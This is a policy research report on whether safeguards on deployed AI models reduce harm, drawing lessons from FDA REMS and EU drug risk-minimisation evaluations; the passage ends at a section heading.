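# Measuring whether safeguards on deployed AI models reduce harm

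## What drug programs and AI safeguards have in common, and what it means to reduce harm

Companies that release general-purpose AI models, which write text, code and images on request, limit what people may do with them. A model refuses some requests, a filter blocks others, and certain features are available only to users who verify their identity. A safeguard is any such measure that a developer applies to a released model to prevent harmful use. Testers can count how often a safeguard stops a forbidden request, but there is little evidence on whether safeguards reduce the number of people harmed.

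Drug regulators have faced a similar question for decades. Some medicines help most of the patients who need them but badly injure a few. Regulators keep these drugs on sale under conditions, such as requiring doctors to take a course or pharmacists to check a pregnancy test before dispensing. Regulators and researchers have tried many ways to find out whether these conditions protect anyone, with mixed success. Their methods are a useful starting point for AI, although models differ from drugs in ways that matter a lot for measurement.

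### Risk programs for medicines

Every prescription drug in the United States carries a label that describes its risks. For a small number of drugs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides that the label is not enough and requires a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. Congress gave the agency this power in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. A REMS is the American form of a risk-minimisation program, a set of measures beyond the label that a regulator requires so that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks.

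FDA's *REMS Logic Model* (2024), a draft guidance for manufacturers, sets out the possible parts. The lightest are a leaflet for patients and a plan for informing doctors. For drugs that people may abuse or overdose on, the agency can also ask for special packaging or a disposal system. The heaviest parts go by the name of elements to assure safe use, or ETASU. The FDA may require them when a drug works but carries a serious risk that would otherwise keep it off the market. There are six types:

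- training, experience or certification for prescribers
- certification for the pharmacies, practitioners or clinics that dispense the drug
- dispensing only in certain settings, such as hospitals
- dispensing only on evidence of safe conditions, such as a laboratory result
- monitoring of each patient
- enrolment of each patient in a registry

Thalidomide and two related drugs, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They can cause severe birth defects, so their safety programs include pregnancy testing. In November 2026 the FDA required changes to make the programs less burdensome. According to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), some patients may now test at home, and the programs no longer include certain patient surveys. Surveys are a common way to check whether patients understand a risk, so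 the changes probably remove some evidence about the programs as well as some work.

The FDA has approved more than 300 REMS since 2008, according to its *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard*, and most have ended. In the journal article *REMS Logic Model*, Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato (2025) counted 73 programs active on 15 January 2025, of which 69 had ETASU. In late 2014 there were about 75 programs, but nearly half were purely informational, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article for family physicians.

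The total has changed again since that January count. In June 2025, the FDA ended the program for the antipsychotic clozapine (FDA, 2025). That month it also dropped the requirements for six CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*). The FDA has also added programs, including one for iberdomide that served as the model for the thalidomide changes.

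The European Union requires a risk management plan with every application to market a medicine, according to *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation*, a 2026 review. If a drug needs measures like those in a REMS, they go in Part V of the plan.

### Safeguards on AI models

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) updates a review that more than 30 governments and international bodies advise on. It sorts technical safeguards by when developers apply them: while training the model, while building it into a product, or after release. Other safeguards are administrative, such as access controls, which limit who may use a model or a capability, and usage policies. A usage policy consists of written rules on what users may do and the enforcement of those rules.

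| Safeguard | Plain example | Nearest part of a REMS |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A model declines to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen | None |
| Filter | A separate program scans a draft answer and blocks it | A pharmacist's check of a laboratory result |
| Identity or credential check | A developer opens advanced security features only to vetted researchers | Prescriber certification |
| Age limit | A companion chatbot admits only adults | Evidence of safe conditions |
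| Monitoring and account bans | A developer spots an account that mass-produces phishing emails and closes it | Patient monitoring and registries |
| Watermark | A hidden mark in a generated image lets a news site trace its origin | None |
| Usage policy | Written rules forbid impersonating real people, and staff act on breaches | Patient leaflet and signed agreement |

Developers usually stack several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. This is sensible, but it makes evaluation harder. If a filter and an account ban would each have stopped the same fraudster, removing just one changes nothing, so an evaluator who studies them separately could conclude that both are useless.

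Developers have also added safeguards before any harm was observed. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the protections on new models because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Such a precaution may be well worth having, but there is no earlier count of injuries to judge it against.

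### Harm reduction as a difference

A safeguard reduces harm if total harm is lower with it than it would have been without it. The second half of that comparison is the counterfactual: what would have happened over the same period without the safeguard. In symbols,

R = E[H without the safeguard] − E[H with the safeguard]

where H is the total harm in the period, E is the expected value (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) and R is the reduction. H has to include harm that people do with other tools. Otherwise a safeguard gets credit for displacement, which is harmful activity that moves to another product, place or method when a developer or regulator restricts one. It also has to include harm from the safeguard itself, such as a patient who goes without a needed drug. The same quantity can then take a more practical form:

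net harm reduction = harm prevented − harm displaced − harm the safeguard causes

In an invented example, fraudsters would carry out 500 scams a year without a certain filter, 100 of them with the model and 400 by other means. With the filter, they carry out 40 with the model and 445 by other means. The filter also blocks some honest questions about suspicious messages, so five people fall for scams they would otherwise have recognised. The total is 490, so the filter has prevented ten scams, but the developer's own records would show a fall of 60 in scams carried out with the model.

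Misuse displaced from a closed AI model would most obviously move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues put them less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025, and the gap had been shrinking. Modified open-weight image generators are already the most common means of making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, so we can learn very little about how much of it people produce from a fall in requests to a closed image model. Displacement need not be complete, though. Some people give up, and others do less damage because they move to a weaker tool.

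Evaluators often can't use harm before a safeguard as the counterfactual, because the safeguard was in place from the start. The FDA imposes many REMS on the day it approves the drug, and in those cases it advises manufacturers to work out a baseline from clinical trials, published studies or other drugs. AI developers have the same problem when they release a new model with its safeguards already on.

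People may also have behaved safely without being told to. For *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (2023), Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues interviewed 31 doctors who prescribed one of four drugs with demanding programs. The dominant view was that the programs changed little, because the doctors would have counselled and tested their patients anyway. If they are right, a program could have near-perfect compliance and still reduce harm by almost nothing.

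This should be discounted somewhat, because doctors are not neutral judges of their own diligence and 28 of the 31 worked at academic medical centres, where the standard of care is presumably high. One prescriber of riociguat, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs that can cause birth defects, admitted that without the monthly check "we probably would be a little slacker than that." Several thought that the programs did more for doctors who rarely treat the disease. What would happen without a safeguard therefore differs from person to person, and an average across all users can hide a large effect on a few. This is probably normal for AI safeguards, since most users never intended any harm.

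### From a rule to fewer injuries

A safeguard reduces harm only if four things happen: it is in place, it reaches the relevant people, they change their behaviour, and that change lowers the amount of harm. Evaluators who don't check one of these steps have to assume it happened. The same is true of FDA's more detailed version, which divides the path into inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact.

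The first link is the easiest to check. A drug manufacturer can count the warning letters it sent and list who received them. An AI developer can verify that a filter runs on every product that contains the model, including products that other companies sell.

Reaching the intended people is harder. A review cited by Sarpatwari and colleagues found that only 28% of doctors who prescribed long-acting opioids took the continuing education offered under the drugs' REMS between 2012 and 2016. An age limit on a chatbot has a similar weakness, because it reaches only the children the app identifies as children. Reaching people also doesn't guarantee that they learn anything. In a randomised trial of the patient agreement form for the abortion drug mifepristone, patients who read and signed the form before a test knew no more than patients who took the test first, according to RAPS's *Mifepristone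 study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*.

While a REMS covered eltrombopag, a drug that raises platelet counts, doctors prescribed it less for unapproved uses. The FDA later approved the use in question, so it is doubtful how much harm this change in behaviour prevented. With AI, changes in user behaviour are hard to judge from logs, which record a refusal in the same way whether the user gives up, tries again or opens a rival product.

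The last link is harm itself. Opioid overdoses among people on Medicaid, the US insurance program for low-income people, fell after the long-acting opioid REMS began, but the researchers acknowledged that they could not separate its effect from those of many other initiatives with the same aim. An AI developer that bans a ring of romance scammers would similarly need to know whether fewer victims lost money afterwards, and to separate the ban's effect from the effects of whatever banks and police were doing at the time.

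Evaluators sort their measures according to these links. A process indicator measures whether people carried out a program and understood it. Examples are letters delivered, training completed and requests refused. An outcome indicator measures the behaviour or harm the program is meant to change. Knowledge is a borderline case. FDA lists it among outcomes, but notes that it often substitutes for missing data on behaviour and does not necessarily translate into behaviour. A good score on a quiz about the rules is better evidence that a program ran than that it protected anyone, so it belongs with the process indicators.

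The draft guidance also covers how to interpret measures that disagree. FDA asks manufacturers to choose a key performance indicator in advance and then compare the result with the drug's health impact. If the program hits its target but injuries remain worrying, the program works as designed and the design may be wrong, or the health data may be poor. If the program misses its target but injuries are reassuringly low, something else may be protecting patients and the program may be unnecessary, or the program may be protecting them and the manufacturer may have picked the wrong target. Even when both measures look good, FDA wants manufacturers to ask how much of the result the program produced. An AI developer whose filter meets its blocking target while fraud keeps rising is in the first situation, and could not learn this from refusal statistics alone.

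### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Some drugs and AI models are valuable to most users but dangerous in some hands or some uses, so they are made available under conditions rather than banned. In both fields, the seller largely administers those conditions and collects the data on them. US law requires manufacturers to assess whether a drug's risk-management program (REMS) meets its goals, normally after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, but does not specify how. The results have not been reassuring. The US health department's inspector general cast doubt on the programs' effectiveness in 2013, and an FDA poster on 26 long-running programs classed nine as impossible to judge. AI developers have fewer reporting obligations and have commercial reasons to keep their data private, so there is little reason to expect better results from them by default.

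The biggest difference between drug programs and AI safeguards is the people they address. A prescriber is licensed and identifiable, and usually shares the regulator's aim. Most REMS guard against ignorance and oversights, which a reminder can fix. Someone who wants to commit fraud with an AI model has the opposite aim and adapts to whatever stands in the way, so a safeguard that works in its first month may not work in its sixth. Opioid programs are closer to this situation, because some of the harm falls on people who got the drug without a prescription. Many AI safeguards also address people with no bad intent, such as teenagers or users in distress, and an ordinary REMS is a fair comparison for those safeguards.

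Drugs also stay the same for longer than AI models do. Clozapine is the same molecule it was in 1989, when its risk program began, so the FDA had decades of experience to draw on when it re-examined the program in 2024. The FDA treats the first three years of a REMS as the short term and years seven to ten as the long term. Developers replace or update AI models within months. An evaluation on the FDA's schedule would produce results about a model that few people still use, so evaluators have to work faster, or study a type of safeguard across several models and accept that the models differ.

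*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) raises further objections. It discusses approval, where a company must run experiments to a regulator's standard before it may sell a product. Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of that system would fit the most advanced AI models badly, because it is hard to say what the regulated product is, many actors share the work of building and running it, harms may spread from one place to another, and there is deep uncertainty about what the harms will be. Measuring a safeguard after release is a more modest task than licensing a model, and an evaluator can handle the first two problems by stating exactly which product and which company's safeguard is under study. The uncertainty is a more serious problem, because the formula for R needs probabilities and nobody has good ones for a catastrophe that has never happened. The objection is much weaker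 for fraud or harassment, which happen every day.

Drug researchers have insurance claims and hospital files that show who took a drug and what happened next. The FDA removed the fetal-harm requirements for one class of drugs, the endothelin receptor antagonists, based on two decades of human pregnancy data, according to its *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist REMS Information*. The agency says it ended the CAR-T programs partly because reports of the two main side effects had stayed stable.

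Nothing comparable exists for AI. The second full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds it well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. The November 2025 update reports "important evidence gaps" on how effective safeguards are in the real world. It attributes these partly to how quickly developers build and release models, which leaves little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect data on them systematically.

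Bengio and colleagues, whose report covers research published before December 2025, say this leaves policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks locking in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed to harm. More research of the same kind would not remove all of the difficulty, because different groups hold the information about AI use and about harm. Developers have the logs of what users asked and what the model refused. Banks, police forces, hospitals and victims know about the harm, often without knowing that AI was involved. Drug researchers, by contrast, can often find the prescription and the injury in the same patient's file.

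## What US reviews found about REMS

Auditors and academics have reviewed the evidence on REMS several times since 2013. Despite good medical records, they found that for most programs no one could tell whether patients were safer.

### How the FDA assesses a program

The company that sells a drug does most of the work of assessing its REMS. The FDA's letter approving a REMS includes an assessment plan that lists the data the company should collect, such as the number of patients in a registry or the results of a survey about the drug's risks. The law normally requires the company to report to the agency three times in seven years, but for the most serious risks the FDA often wants a report every six or twelve months. Agency staff read each report and write a memo on whether it is complete and whether the program is meeting its goals.

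A company that breaks a REMS risks fines of up to $250,000 per violation, and the FDA can declare the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to ship between states. The assessment plan is not binding in the same way. When auditors looked at the system in 2013, the FDA could penalise a company for reporting late but had no power to act against one that left out data specified in the plan.

### The 2013 audit

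Those auditors work for the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. Their report, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (2013), covers the 199 programs that the FDA approved from March 2008 to the end of 2011. Companies owed at least one report on 57 of them by then, and the FDA supplied its reviewers' memos for 49. The auditors checked for themselves whether the latest reports were complete and on time, but relied on the memos for whether the programs were meeting their goals.

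| Heaviest part of the program | Met all goals | Did not meet all goals | FDA could not tell | Memo gave no finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements to assure safe use (ETASU) | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Plan for informing doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Patient leaflet | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| All programs | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

Seven of the 49 programs were counted as successes, but the other 42 may still have protected patients. A program with several goals counted as a miss if it fell short on one. Among the 21 misses, the most common shortfall was in knowledge of the risks, which was too low among patients in 14 cases and among prescribers in 12, with some overlap. A program can miss a knowledge target and still prevent injuries, for instance because a pharmacist refuses to dispense without a blood test, whether or not the patient understands why. The seven successes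 are also weak evidence of protection, because four were programs built around a leaflet, so their goals were probably about informing patients.

For eight of the 17 undetermined programs, the company's report lacked necessary information. For five, including two of those eight, the FDA distrusted the surveys, usually because they were too small or fell short of its standards. Three reports came too early to show anything, and the reviewers gave no reason for the remaining three.

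Of the 49 reports, 23 left out information requested in the assessment plan, and the FDA's reviewers recommended telling the company in only six of those cases. Ten reports arrived late, by a median of 17 days. The FDA missed its own 60-day target in 28 of the 29 reviews to which the target applied. Of 22 deficiencies that reviewers had found in earlier reports, 19 were still there in the latest ones.

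The law also required the FDA to evaluate the restrictive elements of at least one drug each year. By the end of 2011 it had done so once, for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. At the evaluation meeting, agency and industry representatives said they had no figures on the drug's use before the program and no way to account for changes with other causes. The auditors concluded that the FDA had found no reliable method for judging whether REMS work, and advised it to rely less on surveys. The agency accepted six of their seven recommendations, but said measuring the effect of these programs would always be difficult.

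### Restrictive programs after the audit

In *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMSs)*, Boudes (2017), a consultant to the drug industry, looked for improvement in the following years. Boudes examined 42 programs with ETASU that the FDA issued or modified between December 2011 and late summer 2015. A search of the agency's website and the medical literature for proof that the programs made drugs safer showed that the FDA had published none.

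Of the five relevant studies in the literature, four measured knowledge or compliance. One found that doctors taking a course on opioids raised their share of correct answers from 60% to 84%, but a subset tested two months later scored only 69%. Another found that patients on bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, were not getting the monthly liver tests that the drug's program required. Only the fifth study, on lenalidomide, examined the harm itself. The drug's manufacturer reported no pregnancies among patients or patients' partners and concluded that the program worked. However, the study predates the REMS, and few pregnancies would have occurred even without the program, because multiple myeloma, the main disease the drug treats, rarely affects women young enough to become pregnant.

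Boudes acknowledges that a search like this can't distinguish a program that doesn't work from one whose results a company hasn't published. But it does show that the doctors and patients burdened by these programs had almost no public evidence that the burden was worthwhile.

The assessment plans suggest that better evidence was unlikely to appear later. Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato (2020), in *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*, sorted all 540 measures in the plans for 18 restrictive programs approved from 2014 to 2018. They used RE-AIM, a framework from public health that divides the evaluation of a program into five parts:

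- reach: how many of the intended patients the program covers
- effectiveness: what it changes for those patients
- adoption: how many clinics, pharmacies and professionals take part
- implementation: whether they carry it out as designed
- maintenance: whether it lasts

About 70% of the measures concerned implementation. The median plan had 31 measures, including 18 on implementation and two or three on effectiveness. Even the effectiveness category included surveys of what patients knew. When Toyserkani and colleagues re-sorted the measures by the FDA's categories, only about 5% concerned health outcomes.

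Counting measures has limits, since one good count of injuries is more useful than many entries like the date a website went live. Some of the imbalance is reasonable, because the injuries are often rare and a company needs to know that its program is running before it can assess whether it works. But all 18 plans came after the 2013 audit, and the researchers found no trend over the five years. The FDA was still approving plans that would produce many process indicators and few outcome indicators.

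### The opioid programs

The REMS for extended-release and long-acting opioids, such as slow-release oxycodone, began in 2012 with the unusually direct goal of reducing addiction, overdose and death resulting from inappropriate prescribing, misuse and abuse. Its main component was training in safe prescribing, which manufacturers paid for and doctors did not have to take.

Two outside groups have since read the internal files. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) covers this program and a stricter one for fast-acting fentanyl products. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* review, Heyward, Olson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2019) analysed 9,739 pages they had obtained through a freedom of information request.

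The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed on eight measures for the long-acting opioids. When the FDA reviewed the three-year and four-year reports, it found both times that it had enough data to judge only two measures, both process indicators: how many prescribers had taken a course, and whether the courses covered the right material. It could not judge the other six, which were what prescribers knew, what patients knew, how much people used the drugs, whether doctors prescribed them appropriately, whether patients could still get them, and how many people came to harm.

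By the five-year report, 88,316 prescribers had taken a course, less than half the target of 192,000. The manufacturers blamed competition from other opioid courses and confusion about which ones counted.

The knowledge surveys were weaker evidence than they appeared. In the three-year report, prescribers who had taken a course answered 84.6% of questions correctly, compared with 79.7% for those who had not. The course may have produced that five-point gap, but more careful prescribers may also have been more likely to sign up, and nobody had tested either group beforehand. A year later, about a third of the supposedly untrained group said they had taken a course, which could have hidden a real effect. The response rate for patient surveys fell from 21.5% in the two-year report to 3.4% in the five-year one, and those who replied were whiter and better educated than patients on these drugs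 generally.

The fall in overdoses that manufacturers reported was also weak evidence, because the FDA found that both harm and prescribing had started to fall before the program began. In one of the manufacturers' analyses, prescriptions for long-acting opioids dropped by 6.9%, while prescriptions for immediate-release opioids, which the program did not yet cover, dropped by 15.6%. This suggests that something other than the program was reducing prescriptions. It doesn't show that the courses backfired, because doctors use the two kinds of drug for different patients.

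After the three-year report, the FDA suggested following prescribers before and after training and comparing them with prescribers who had not trained. The companies had not done this by the five-year report in 2017. The agency's outside advisers wanted long-term studies and possibly a randomised trial, according to *REMS Assessment Challenges Shine Through In Opioids Review* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. *Opioid REMS* (2016), also in Pink Sheet, summarises the FDA's view at the time that the surveillance data gave little evidence of a change in safety but did not show that the program was ineffective.

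In 2018 the FDA changed the goal of its opioid REMS, which now also covers immediate-release opioids, from reducing overdoses to educating prescribers and other health workers. The new goal is easier to measure, but it omits the outcome people cared about. Heyward and colleagues accused the agency of abandoning its efforts to measure the program's effect on prescribing and harm. The FDA called the accusation an error, according to FDAnews' *FDA Fires Back at Study Critiquing Opioid REMS Strategy* (2020).

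The documents mostly support the researchers. In its review of the five-year report, the FDA wrote that the surveillance data was meant to monitor trends, not to assess the program's impact, and it asked the companies to stop comparing safety before and after the program. Some of the researchers had stakes in the subject. One was an unpaid witness for the City of Baltimore in its lawsuit against opioid manufacturers, and another co-founded a consultancy whose clients include plaintiffs in opioid cases. But their main finding doesn't depend on trusting them, because the FDA had itself concluded that it could not tell whether the program was meeting its goal.

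The fentanyl program, which required prescribers and pharmacies to be certified, did no better. After three years and again after four, the FDA could not tell whether the program was meeting its overall goal. After five, it decided that the program was not, partly because many patients were getting the drugs without the opioid tolerance needed to take them safely. The agency had also reported a rise in abuse relative to the number of prescriptions, but later found that these figures were inflated.

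The HHS Office of Inspector General made four recommendations in 2020. The last column of the table shows what happened to them, according to the office's online record.

| Recommendation | FDA's reply in 2020 | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| Use the new registry of fentanyl patients to watch for unapproved uses and unsafe switches between products | Agreed | Implemented, April 2024 |
| Make opioid training compulsory for prescribers | Disagreed | Closed with an "acceptable alternative", April 2024 |
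| Review companies' reports on time and use more information on prescribing trends | Agreed | Implemented, March 2025 |
| Seek simpler powers to fine companies that violate a REMS | Did not explicitly agree, but promised a working group | Implemented, March 2025 |

The auditors and the FDA disagreed mainly about whether training should be compulsory. The auditors wanted it to be, because prescribers decide who gets these drugs, and the FDA's advisers had voted almost unanimously for this in 2016. The FDA replied that it would have to build a system like the one for fentanyl, but much larger, which could keep patients from getting pain relief. Nobody had measured the effect of the voluntary courses, so neither side could estimate how many overdoses compulsory ones would prevent.

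### Why the evidence was missing

Some programs lacked a baseline. There were no figures on isotretinoin use from before its REMS, and no earlier data on unsafe switches between fentanyl products. For long-acting opioids, figures on harm did exist for the years before 2012, but the FDA still could not separate the program's effect from that of other efforts against the opioid epidemic.

The opioid evaluation most needed a comparison group. Insurance claims showed what each doctor prescribed but not who had taken a course, so researchers could not use them to compare trained doctors with untrained ones. Linking claims to training records would have been far easier if someone had planned for it at the start. Planning early would also make AI safeguards easier to evaluate. For example, a developer that introduces a filter in stages can record which accounts had it and when. This takes little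 work during the rollout, and the record may be impossible to reconstruct later.

Another obstacle was that manufacturers commissioned the surveys, chose many of the data sources and wrote the reports. They also had trouble getting information from pharmacies and distributors, partly because of patient confidentiality. The FDA had no single reliable national database of injuries to check the reports against. The fentanyl and long-acting opioid programs also pooled data from several companies, which can hide a problem with one product. The Johns Hopkins request for documents dates from September 2012, but the FDA didn't release the first of them until May 2018, too late for outside researchers to point out a weak survey design while the companies could still fix it.

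Slow reviews made this worse. The FDA took more than a year to tell the opioid manufacturers that the methods in their three-year report were inadequate. Five weeks later, the companies submitted the next report, which used much the same methods.

The FDA's inability to enforce its assessment plans probably explains less than it first appears to. The power to compel missing data would have helped with the eight programs in the 2013 audit that the FDA could not judge for lack of information. It would not have fixed surveys that were too small, because the plans did not say how large they should be. The agency also made little use of the powers it had. It could have penalised companies for the ten late reports, but by the time of the audit it had never taken enforcement action over an assessment. An AI company's voluntary promise to report on its safeguards has the same weakness as an assessment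 plan, and making it binding would help only if it specified a study that could show whether the safeguards reduce harm.

### What the FDA has changed

When the law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees was renewed in 2012, the agency committed to developing better methods for assessing REMS. It held a public meeting on the subject in 2013 and issued draft guidance in 2019. The guidance divides assessment measures into five categories: outreach and communication, implementation and operations, knowledge, safe-use behaviour, and health outcomes. In it, the FDA also invites companies and researchers to develop new methods. A companion draft covered surveys of knowledge, which the auditors had wanted the agency to rely on less.

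The 2024 draft guidance on the REMS logic model moves the planning of measures to the design stage, before a program begins. This addresses the most avoidable failure in the opioid case, where the FDA was still asking the companies for a suitable study years after the courses had started. But such guidance is not binding, so a company can still submit a weak assessment.

The FDA has also sought more money from industry fees to speed up its reviews, as Gingery (2021) reported in *REMS Assessment Review Goals, Resources On The Table For PDUFA VII*. Separately, it proposed publishing both the data on a program's goals and the agency's conclusions about whether the program works, according to Pink Sheet's *Drug Safety*. Routine publication would spare researchers a wait like the one at Johns Hopkins.

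Three of the seven recommendations from 2013 were still open in April 2020. On 31 March 2025, the HHS Office of Inspector General closed two of them as implemented. One was that the FDA review companies' reports on time, and the other was that it seek legal authority to enforce its assessment plans. The public record does not show what the FDA did to implement them. The FDA could satisfy the second recommendation by asking Congress for the authority, even if Congress refused, so the closure does not show that assessment plans are now enforceable.

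## What European effectiveness studies found

Since July 2012, European drug law has required companies to evaluate the extra safety measures that come with some medicines. Several groups of researchers have reviewed the resulting studies, and their reviews show how often the studies produced an answer and what kind of answer it was.

### The duty to evaluate

European regulators classify a drug's label, patient leaflet, pack size and prescription status as routine measures. The duty applies mainly to additional measures, meaning anything beyond these. Most additional measures only inform people. Essink, Zomerdijk and colleagues (2023), in *Duration of Effectiveness Evaluation of Additional Risk Minimisation Measures*, counted 134 medicines that the EU authorised with additional measures between July 2012 and the end of 2021. Of these, 131 had educational material, such as a guide for doctors.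 Only seven had a program to control access, whereas most current REMS include restrictions.

The details are in Module XVI of the EU's guidance on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP), which covers drug safety monitoring. The module first took effect in 2014. The current version, *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), is the third revision and took effect on 6 August 2024. In August 2025 the EMA added *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum I* (2025), on drugs that can harm an unborn child.

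Companies must monitor the outcomes of their measures, but regulators are supposed to request a dedicated study only when the risk is of major importance to patients and public health. Essink and colleagues found a planned study for 63 of the 134 medicines, or 47%. For the others, companies planned to rely on routine monitoring, such as reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. The European Medicines Agency's advice on methods, *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum II* (2024), states that comparing trends in such reports is not enough to demonstrate that a measure works.

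In the second revision, the agency suggested a first check 12 to 18 months after a measure began and another in time for the renewal of the drug's licence at five years. In the third, it suggests a first check within 12 to 24 months and a full evaluation within four years. It also gives fuller advice on what to measure at each step, from the delivery of the materials to patients' health. Companies should set their criteria for success in advance and justify them. Regulators can also ask them to look for unintended effects, such as patients switching to a riskier drug or going without one that would have helped them.

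Companies usually introduce a measure everywhere at once, so there may be no group without it for comparison. The agency therefore advises companies to take a series of measurements before and after the measure begins, where feasible. When a measure begins on the day the drug goes on sale, the company has to use a reference value from elsewhere, as the FDA also advises, and justify the choice.

This advice applies to new measures and new studies. So far, researchers have mostly reviewed studies from before the third revision, and few of those included any comparison.

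### Studies without a baseline

Mazzaglia, Straus and colleagues (2017), in *Study Design and Evaluation of Risk Minimization Measures*, reviewed 59 company studies of heart, hormone and metabolic drugs. The researchers worked for European regulators and could read unpublished reports. Only 15 of the studies were designed to look at whether the harm became rarer or milder. The other 44 looked at what doctors and patients knew or did.

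Fifty-one of the studies collected data only after the measure was in place, and just one used the kind of before-and-after series that the agency now recommends. A reference value could have replaced the missing baseline, but none of the 59 analysis plans included one, so most of these studies had no counterfactual.

Regulators considered 17 of the 24 completed studies satisfactory, meaning that the data was good enough to act on, whether or not the measures worked. In four of the 17, the data showed that people were not following the safety restrictions.

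*A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Vora, Artime and colleagues, 2018) searched the EU's public register of post-approval studies. It found 19 evaluations with results among 872 entries up to August 2016. Eleven were surveys and eight used existing medical records. The studies reported success on 21 of their 42 indicators. Of the rest, seven were inconclusive, one succeeded in the UK but was inconclusive in Germany, and 13 had too little information to judge.

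The reviewers counted none of the 42 as a failure because they had no such category. They recorded indicators that missed their thresholds as inconclusive, along with those that had insufficient evidence. "Half succeeded" is a fair summary of this review, but the review doesn't show how many measures did not work.

### Who answers the surveys

In a 2019 review, Artime and Qizilbash combined the results of 24 European surveys. Only about 5% of the health professionals whom companies invited took part. The review also gives a participation rate of 89%, which is the share of eligible professionals who finished the questionnaire. A reader who saw only the 89% would not know how few of those invited took part. About half of the surveys reached their planned size, and of the eight that included patients or carers, only two recruited as many of them as planned.

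A low response rate can bias a survey if the people who answer differ from those who don't, and doctors who volunteer for a quiz on drug safety may differ from those who ignore it. Suppose 1,000 doctors are invited, 50 answer, and 40 of those know the rule. The survey result is 80%, but the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, depending on what the other 950 know. Either extreme is unlikely, but the survey can't rule them out, and sending more invitations wouldn't narrow that range if the response rate stayed the same. An AI developer that surveys users about its usage policy would have the same problem, although it could at least use its logs to check whether respondents behave like non-respondents.

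Among those who answered, more than 60% of professionals gave the right answer on 77% of the questions, but patients reached that level on only 38%. After 59% of the studies, regulators asked for further action, such as sending the materials out again or revising them.

These scores would matter more if better scores went with fewer injuries. The systematic review *Risk Minimisation Evaluation with Process Indicators and Behavioural or Health Outcomes* (2020) found that only 18 of 102 evaluations could test this by measuring both process indicators and behavioural or health outcomes for the same drug. Three of those had results from an analysis correlating the two. One found fewer bad outcomes where the process indicators were better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The other two found no such trend.

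Three analyses are far too few to show that process indicators are useless. But seven years after evaluation became mandatory, there was hardly any European evidence that a better survey score meant safer patients. A more basic problem was that only 57% of professionals in the median survey had received the materials. The materials can't prevent harm if professionals never receive them, so receipt is one process indicator that companies should collect.

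### Why 82.1% is not a success rate

*Review of Studies Evaluating Effectiveness of Risk Minimization Measures* (Grupstra, Goedecke and colleagues, 2023) examined 93 studies that the European Medicines Agency's safety committee assessed from 2016 to 2021. Nearly 40% reached no conclusion about whether the measure worked. Of the studies that reached a conclusion, 82.1% found the measure effective.

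About half of all the studies found that a measure worked (the percentages imply 46 of 93). Only about 60% of the studies reached a conclusion, with 49% favourable and 11% not. The success rate is about four in five if the inconclusive studies are excluded.

Many of the measures in the 40 inconclusive studies may have worked. The true success rate could be anywhere from 49%, if none of them did, to 89%, if all did. The 82.1% figure is right only if these measures succeeded as often as the others. Grupstra and colleagues found only minor differences in design and data sources between studies that found a measure effective, studies that found it ineffective and inconclusive studies, which gives this assumption some support. However, similar study designs don't guarantee that the measures were equally effective.

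The bigger problem is the quality of the 49 favourable results. About 77% of the 93 studies were cross-sectional, meaning that they took a snapshot at one point in time. If the favourable ones had the same mix, about 38 of the 49 were snapshots. That would leave about 11 favourable studies in every 100 that relied on some other design, and even these did not necessarily have a comparison from before the measure. (This is a rough estimate, because some studies combined designs.)

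A survey taken at one point in time can show that most doctors know a rule, but not that they learned it from the company's booklet. Suppose a company sets a threshold of 80% and finds that 85% of doctors know the rule. The booklet meets the threshold even if 84% would have known the rule without it. In that case, only one doctor in a hundred learned the rule from the booklet, and its effect on injuries is probably smaller still.

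Studies that reach a conclusion are not necessarily better than those that don't. *Limitations Reported in Evaluating Effectiveness of Risk Minimization Measures in the EU* (Grupstra, Goedecke and Gardarsdottir, 2024) examined 64 company studies, 25 of them inconclusive. Survey problems such as unrepresentative samples were among the most common limitations overall, but missing or misclassified data in existing records came up more often in the inconclusive studies. Regulators may be more willing to accept the familiar flaws of surveys than gaps in medical records. If so, a company that tries to measure prescribing or injuries is more likely to get an inconclusive result than one that runs a survey.

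### Sponsors and thresholds

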